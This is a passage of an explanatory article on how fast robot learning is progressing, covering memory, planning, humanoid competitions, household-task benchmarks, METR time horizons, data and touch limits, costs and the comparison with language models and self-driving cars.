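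For the long-term part, the model compresses its earlier observations into written notes, which let it remember up to 15 minutes, according to Understanding AI. A note that the robot has added the salt takes up almost no space and solves the problem with the soup. But the notes have to be accurate and include whatever turns out to matter later. If the salt missed the pot but the note records it as added, the robot will rely on the note and leave the soup unsalted.

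The company says that MEM makes complex tasks of more than ten minutes possible, more than twice as long as the dishwasher demonstration. Judging how dependable the robot is over that time would require a success rate. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7, a general model, on tasks that require the robot to remember what it saw earlier. On every task, it did as well as or better than models with the same kind of memory that the developers had trained specially for those tasks. Developers can therefore make memory a standard part of a general policy instead of adding it separately for each task.

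### Whether a separate model can do the planning

Theophile Gervet, the president of the robotics company Genesis AI, isn't worried about long tasks. He told Understanding AI that companies like his should build skills that last five to ten minutes, and he expects the developers of general-purpose AI to solve the planning that connects those skills. For example, a language model would plan for the robot to empty the dishwasher before it cooks, and the robot's own policy would do both jobs.

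Some evidence supports this division of labour. π0.7's automatic coach, a separate policy that only chooses instructions, did about as well as a person. RAX's language-model agent combined stored programs for a chair, cups and a bucket into one long task. General models are also improving quickly. 极客公园 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 has changed what some roboticists expect, because it can attempt an unfamiliar task, look at the result and correct itself, whereas a conventional robot policy may keep repeating a movement that doesn't work.

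The Understanding AI article questions whether planning and doing can be separated so cleanly. People often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan, and a system that uses different models for planning and doing may not adapt as quickly. For example, someone assembling a cabinet feels a screw turn without gripping and realises that the hole is too wide. A planner that receives only camera images and a report that the step is finished would carry on, and the shelf would fall down later.

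RAX's success also depended on a closer connection between the agent and the robot's control code than Gervet describes. After the robot's attempts to grasp the chair failed, the agent rewrote the grasping program so that the robot reached deeper. A planner that controls a neural network through written instructions can't make such a change directly. It can instruct the network to grasp deeper, but this works only if the network has learned to turn that instruction into the right movement.

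## What the measurements say about the speed of progress

Gervet's plan assumes that general-purpose AI will soon plan long jobs and that robots will soon do short ones reliably. Testing such claims about speed requires taking the same measurement at different times, and most evidence about robots doesn't include repeated measurements.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
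| Demonstration | The robot did the task at least once | How often it fails |
| Company test | A success rate in conditions the company chose | Whether outsiders would get the same result |
| Independent benchmark | How several systems do on the same tasks | Whether the tasks resemble useful work |
| Deployment record | How much work the robot does, and with how much help | Whether it would do as well elsewhere |

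Deployment records are the most relevant to autonomy, but they are scarce. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, reports through Physical Intelligence that throughput and reliability improved significantly with each model from π0 to π0.6, but a company can leave periods of poor performance out of such an account. Humanoids have also started work at Hyundai and BMW, though an AFP report in The Standard (2026) describes these as trials.

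### The sprint record

At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in 2025, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres. At the second, in August 2026, the best time fell from 9.39 seconds to 8.86 and then to 8.64 within five days, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). The human record, set by Usain Bolt, is 9.58 seconds. The winning time over 1,500 metres fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 2 minutes 22, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026).

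These race times are real measurements because the distance is fixed and anyone can time the race, but two annual results can't establish a trend. If the 100-metre time kept shrinking in the same proportion each year, the winner in 2028 would average more than 220 kilometres an hour. The times also reflect improvements in both motors and control, so they don't show how much of the gain came from learning.

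A race time doesn't measure what happens after the finish line, where several robots, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier. Staff carried almost all of the robots away on stretchers. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that robots at the same Games struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026) reports that experts still see humanoids mostly in demonstrations, performances and research.

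### Holson's Humanoid Olympics

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who now works at OpenAI, thinks people care more about chores than about sport. In September 2025, he set 15 tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, including opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. The first robot to do each task would win a medal. It had to work autonomously, in a video without cuts, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

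He expected the easiest tasks to be completed within a month or two and the hardest to take a year or more. About three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed most of them completed. Understanding AI reports 10 completed tasks, while Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports 11. The difference is probably the orange-peeling task, in which the robot broke the rules by using a tool.

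The company had trained an existing model further on each task, with less than nine hours of data for most of them. When it gave the same training to a model that had been trained on images and text but not on robot data, that model completed none of the tasks. Broad training on robot data therefore made new skills much easier to learn. This is good evidence of transfer, though not of transfer between skills learned in sequence.

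On average, the robot succeeded 52% of the time. Understanding AI reports that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. If a person always succeeds, and the robot's failures take as long as its successes, the robot would complete 5% to 13% as many tasks per hour as the person.

Under Holson's rules, a robot needs to succeed only once to win a medal, so a medal doesn't show that the robot is reliable. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of producing at least one video of a success in 20 attempts. To its credit, Physical Intelligence published its success rate, which the contest didn't require.

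In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, turning to page 67 of a paperback and putting a cover on a duvet. More than seven months later, about a week after the Beijing games, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

The closest result since then is probably Figure's Helix 2.5 making a bed, but Figure scored only the pillows and duvet, while Holson also requires a top and a bottom sheet. The first list took three months, and after seven months apparently no task on the second had been completed, which shows how much the apparent speed of progress depends on who picks the tasks.

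### Independent benchmarks

Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge provides a comparison across two years. A simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base must complete whole household activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot's Q-score for an activity is 1 if it succeeds completely and otherwise the share of the goal conditions it met.

| | Winner in 2025 | A²-MEAS in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
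| Household tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Time limit, compared with the average human demonstration | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Test cases | Hidden | Public |
| Complete success | 12.4% | 45.4% |
| Q-score | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The 2025 results come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and those for A²-MEAS come from its developers' own records in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). Developers can tune a system to the public test cases, so the organisers use hidden cases for the final ranking of the top entries. They also forbid teams to combine the best of several runs (BEHAVIOR Challenge rules, 2026).

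The 2025 results suggest how much the public cases might overstate a system's performance. Among the top four teams, one did slightly better on the hidden cases and three did worse. The largest drop was from 12.8% to 7.6%. If A²-MEAS's success rate fell by the same proportion, it would still be about 27%, more than twice that of the 2025 winner.

The 2026 test was harder in other ways too. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), a report on the second-place entry, notes that the number of houses rose from three to seven. However, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains that the 50 old tasks returned with the same demonstrations, so teams had an extra year to work on them. Progress was clearly fast, but comparing the two years' results can't give a precise rate.

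Two other benchmarks let researchers compare older and newer models on the same tasks. RoboChallenge tests policies on 30 tasks with physical robots, and its organisers release videos and recordings of the trials (*RoboChallenge*, 2025). RoboLab, run by NVIDIA, has 120 simulated tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects.

| Benchmark | π0 (October 2024) | π0.5 (April 2025) | Best result listed |
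|---|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge, February 2026 | 9% | 17.7% | 37.3% (DM0) |
| RoboLab, November 2026 | 5.0% | 28.0% | 86.0% (AMP1) |

The measured speed of progress from π0 to π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released less than six months apart, depends heavily on the test. The improvement implies that the success rate doubles every 178 days on RoboChallenge and every 70 days on RoboLab. The RoboChallenge figures are from Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a collection of benchmark results.

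A success rate also can't keep doubling. One more doubling would take 37.3% to 74.6%, and the next would pass 100%. NVIDIA points out that a benchmark stops distinguishing between systems once they all score above 90%.

AMP1's lead over π0.5 isn't purely due to better learned movements, because AMP1 is a language-model agent and receives depth information that π0.5 doesn't. The result is still striking because AMP1 also succeeded in 79.1% of trials on the most complex tasks, compared with 13.5% for π0.5.

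In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities ran more than 600 pairwise comparisons of seven policies on physical robots. The comparisons covered far more scenes than one laboratory could, but they rank the policies rather than measure absolute skill, because a policy can win a comparison even when both fail the task.

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reviews RoboArena, RoboLab and a third benchmark, MolmoSpaces. It finds that no model dominates all three and that older ones, especially π0.5, have held up well. The review placed π0.5 second on RoboLab, but thirteen systems now rank above it there. It also reports that some teams that volunteered as RoboArena evaluators often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. The RoboArena site now marks models that have had few comparisons.

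Simulated tests can also hide how slowly a system computes its actions. The BEHAVIOR rules allow one second of computing per simulated step, and the demonstrations run at about 30 frames a second. If the test uses the same rate, a policy may take about 30 seconds to compute one second of movement. That is reasonable for comparing abilities, but real objects can keep moving while a robot computes.

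*Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) measures this difference with tasks that the robot must complete within a time limit. When computing time counted in full, people steering the robot scored 85.4% overall, while the automated methods struggled to finish any tasks. Some of these methods began correctly but ran out of time. A faster computer would help them, so their low scores don't necessarily mean they lacked the skill.

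### No doubling time for the length of robot tasks

None of these benchmarks measures growth in the length of tasks that robots can complete. The published results on long tasks, such as Figure's dishwasher demonstration and Physical Intelligence's memory method, are single data points from different robots doing different work. No existing data series can be used to estimate a doubling time for the length of robot tasks.

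*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) does report a doubling time, but for a different quantity, the best average score on six manipulation tasks. It tested general AI models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon 20 times on each task and gave points for partial progress. Between July and October 2026, the best average score doubled every 53.9 days (95% confidence interval: 36.1 to 59.5 days). The models rarely completed a whole task.

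At that rate, the score doubles only about twice in three or four months. Like a success rate, the score has a ceiling, and from an average of 20% it would pass 100% in about 125 days. Dropping one record-setting model at a time gives doubling times between 44.3 and 61.1 days. The trend shows that general models are quickly getting better at controlling robots, but doubling the score on a short task doesn't mean a robot has learned to do a task twice as long.

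BEHAVIOR could supply the missing series. Its 20,000 demonstrations last almost six minutes on average, and the organisers know the length of each. They could measure how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, then repeat the test on the same tasks every year to see how the curve changes. Someone would then have to check the result on physical robots.

### METR's time horizon for software

Researchers already have such a series for software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them tasks, most of them in software, and records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

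chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the model's chance of success on a task of length h is 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%. The number b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, not that the model itself works for five hours.

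METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. This change in the test raised the measured time horizon of the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*).

The growth rate also depends on the period. METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The new tasks give doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over two years, these three rates would multiply the horizon by about 11, 48 and 290. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes forecasts made only a month earlier, including a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, as too low.

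### Why the 2026 horizons are uncertain

METR can estimate a time horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time, only if the model fails enough of METR's tasks. The best models now solve so many of these tasks that few remain useful for the estimate. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

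The human times are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval was about 12 hours, 2.3 times the central estimate. A correction to the method in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

*How to game the METR plot* records a dispute over whether results this uncertain justify any conclusion. One objection concerns the shape of the curve, and the reply is that many other curves fit the data and show the same exponential growth. This is a good defense of the trend, but the horizon of an individual model is still just as uncertain.

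A 50% success rate is also far below what most work requires. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t / h)^b equals 0.25, so

80% horizon = h × 0.25^(1/b)

With an invented b of 0.7 and Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 320 minutes, the 80% horizon is about 44 minutes. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at 27 seconds, but it isn't reliable that far from the 50% point. Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon but doesn't necessarily slow its growth. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

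### Whether AI research itself is speeding up

AI models with longer horizons could speed up AI research, which could then lengthen horizons further. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), sees little sign of this in OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he reads as flat. Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its own research.

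These findings are compatible with rapid growth in METR's horizons, because agents can do only part of a research project. Suppose agents do half of the work ten times as fast and leave the other half unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 / 10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so it runs 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would only double the pace, because waiting for experiments, choosing questions and checking results would still take as long as before. If agents took over those parts too, the pace could rise quickly, so a flat result so far isn't strong evidence about later years.

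### Why a software horizon is not a robot forecast

METR's method works because software tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for AI models. Physical tasks don't follow this pattern. A robot can sort parcels for hours, but catching an egg, which takes a second, was still on Holson's unclaimed list. Physical Intelligence's co-founder Karol Hausman told Understanding AI that robots can do acrobatics that are very hard for people, but that picking up a Coke can is very difficult for them. If tasks were ordered by how long they take people, a robot's results might show no clear point at which success falls to half.

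Horizons differ even among tasks done entirely on a computer. According to PulseAugur's *AI's autonomous task completion time horizon doubles every 7 months*, an automated summary of a METR analysis, models have much shorter horizons when they use a computer through its screen than when they write software, though both horizons grow at similar rates. *Think Fast* (2026) found that when models had to answer without reasoning step by step, their horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject, though these estimates are noisy. If growth varies this much among computer tasks, we can't assume that robots' ability to handle objects will improve at the same rate as models' performance on METR's software tasks.

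Better software can still help robots. RAX wrote its own control programs, and language-model agents hold the top two places on RoboLab. But these agents also need bodies that move precisely, and they have to make decisions quickly enough.

### Goldberg's data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model, and no comparable amount of robot data exists. Xinrui Bi of the robot maker AgiBot told AFP that a lack of data is why robots can't yet run fully on their own at scale.

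One reply is that companies are now recording data very quickly. Index, Figure's collection of human activity, grows by about 2,100 years of video per year. At that rate, it would reach 100,000 years of video in about 48 years, or in about five if the rate doubled every year. This comparison favors Figure, because an hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, and the videos contain neither robot commands nor the forces on a person's hands.

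Physical Intelligence argues more convincingly that a model doesn't need examples of everything, only enough variety to learn new tasks from a little data, as its robot did with Holson's tasks. But those policies still failed about half the time. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards generalisation seems to take ten times as much data. A task learned from 8 hours of recordings would then need 80 hours to work in more varied conditions and 800 for the next step. Lack of data therefore seems to be less of an obstacle to learning a skill than to making it dependable.

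Goldberg doesn't think the gap is permanent either. He expects conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, after which they can collect data as they work. Ultra's robots already do this to some extent.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are collecting the wrong data. People rely on a very rich sense of touch to handle objects, and a video of their hands doesn't record what they feel, so in his view more video won't give robots human dexterity.

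Holson once held a similar view, and chose the key and peanut butter tasks partly because he thought a robot would need to sense force to do them. Physical Intelligence's robot did both with cameras alone. A camera close to the fingers can show rubber bending, bread flattening or a knife deflecting, and the policy can infer the force from that. This is strong evidence that robots need touch for fewer tasks than experts had assumed.

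In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview with Physical Intelligence, the company says that remotely steered robots could already clean a whole house more than a decade ago. This shows that the hardware can do the work. It doesn't show that a policy can learn the work without touch, because the person steering the robot draws on a lifetime of experience with touch when judging from a screen how hard to squeeze something.

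The tasks that remained open are consistent with a narrower version of Brooks's claim, that touch should matter most when fingers close around an object, because they hide it from the camera. In the original key task, someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot has to turn the right key into position without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence let its robot pick the key up from a table, and Holson listed the harder, original version as unclaimed in January. A direct test would train the same robot on such tasks with and without touch sensors.

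### Generalisation and cost

Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's publication, argues that besides better hands, robots need to handle new situations with little new data, work for hours without breaking down, and cost little to build, train and repair. It predicts that this will take many years, perhaps decades. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, also sees generalisation as an obstacle, but expects robotics to take off if companies solve it. Home robots have so far succeeded only when their makers restricted both the job and the shape of the machine, as with robot vacuums.

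Generalisation has begun to improve measurably. Helix 2.5 and π0.7 both worked in conditions missing from their training, though unreliably. Results on BEHAVIOR are more mixed. A²-MEAS scored 27.2% with a single model for all 100 tasks, more than twice the winning score of 2025 on 50 tasks. It scored 40.6% with several models, so using one model for all the tasks still reduced performance considerably.

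Invented numbers can illustrate the argument about cost. A robot that costs $20,000 a year, including repairs, and works 2,000 hours a year costs $10 an hour. Doing one human hour's work then costs $100 if the robot is a tenth as fast as a person, and $20 if it is half as fast. A robot doesn't need to sleep, so its owner could run it for 6,000 hours a year, which would cut those costs by two-thirds. Slowness matters little for laundry that nobody needs until morning. Failures matter more, because someone has to find and fix them, and the calculation leaves out that person's time.

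John Black of Brain Corp, which makes robots for cleaning floors and checking shelves, told AFP that systems controlled by VLAs are nowhere near the required safety level, because even their developers can't fully see why they act as they do. Some of the danger comes from the humanoid shape, since a robot with legs can fall on someone. Holson prefers arms on a wheeled base, which avoids that problem but can't climb stairs.

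### Whether robotics will follow language models

Optimists answer most of these objections by pointing to language models, which also failed at simple things until developers trained them on enough varied data. After that, the models picked up new tasks with little or no additional data. Physical Intelligence applies this argument to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for machines but picking up the pieces is hard. It attributes the paradox mainly to missing data, because people have written down how to play chess but not how to move an arm while washing a pan. Vedder adds a later stage in which practice in simulation would make robots reliable, as practice on problems with checkable answers did for language models.

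The Humanoid Olympics support the first half of this analogy, since robots completed most of the tasks with robot pre-training and none without it. Robots also don't have to repeat the whole path, because their developers can start from a model that can already recognize a teapot. Holson credits this head start for some of the speed that surprised him.

The analogy with language models is weaker once a robot can do a task some of the time. Language models became useful while they were still unreliable because a reader can ignore a bad answer, but when a robot drops a pan, the mistake has happened before anyone can reject it. Language-model developers could also send an improved model to millions of users overnight and learn from their reactions, while a robotics company has to build, deliver and maintain every robot that would provide such feedback.

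Self-driving cars may therefore be a better precedent. Like robots, they learn from data and act in the physical world, where mistakes can hurt people. Holson points out that Waymo had cars on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. After Physical Intelligence's results, he cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.
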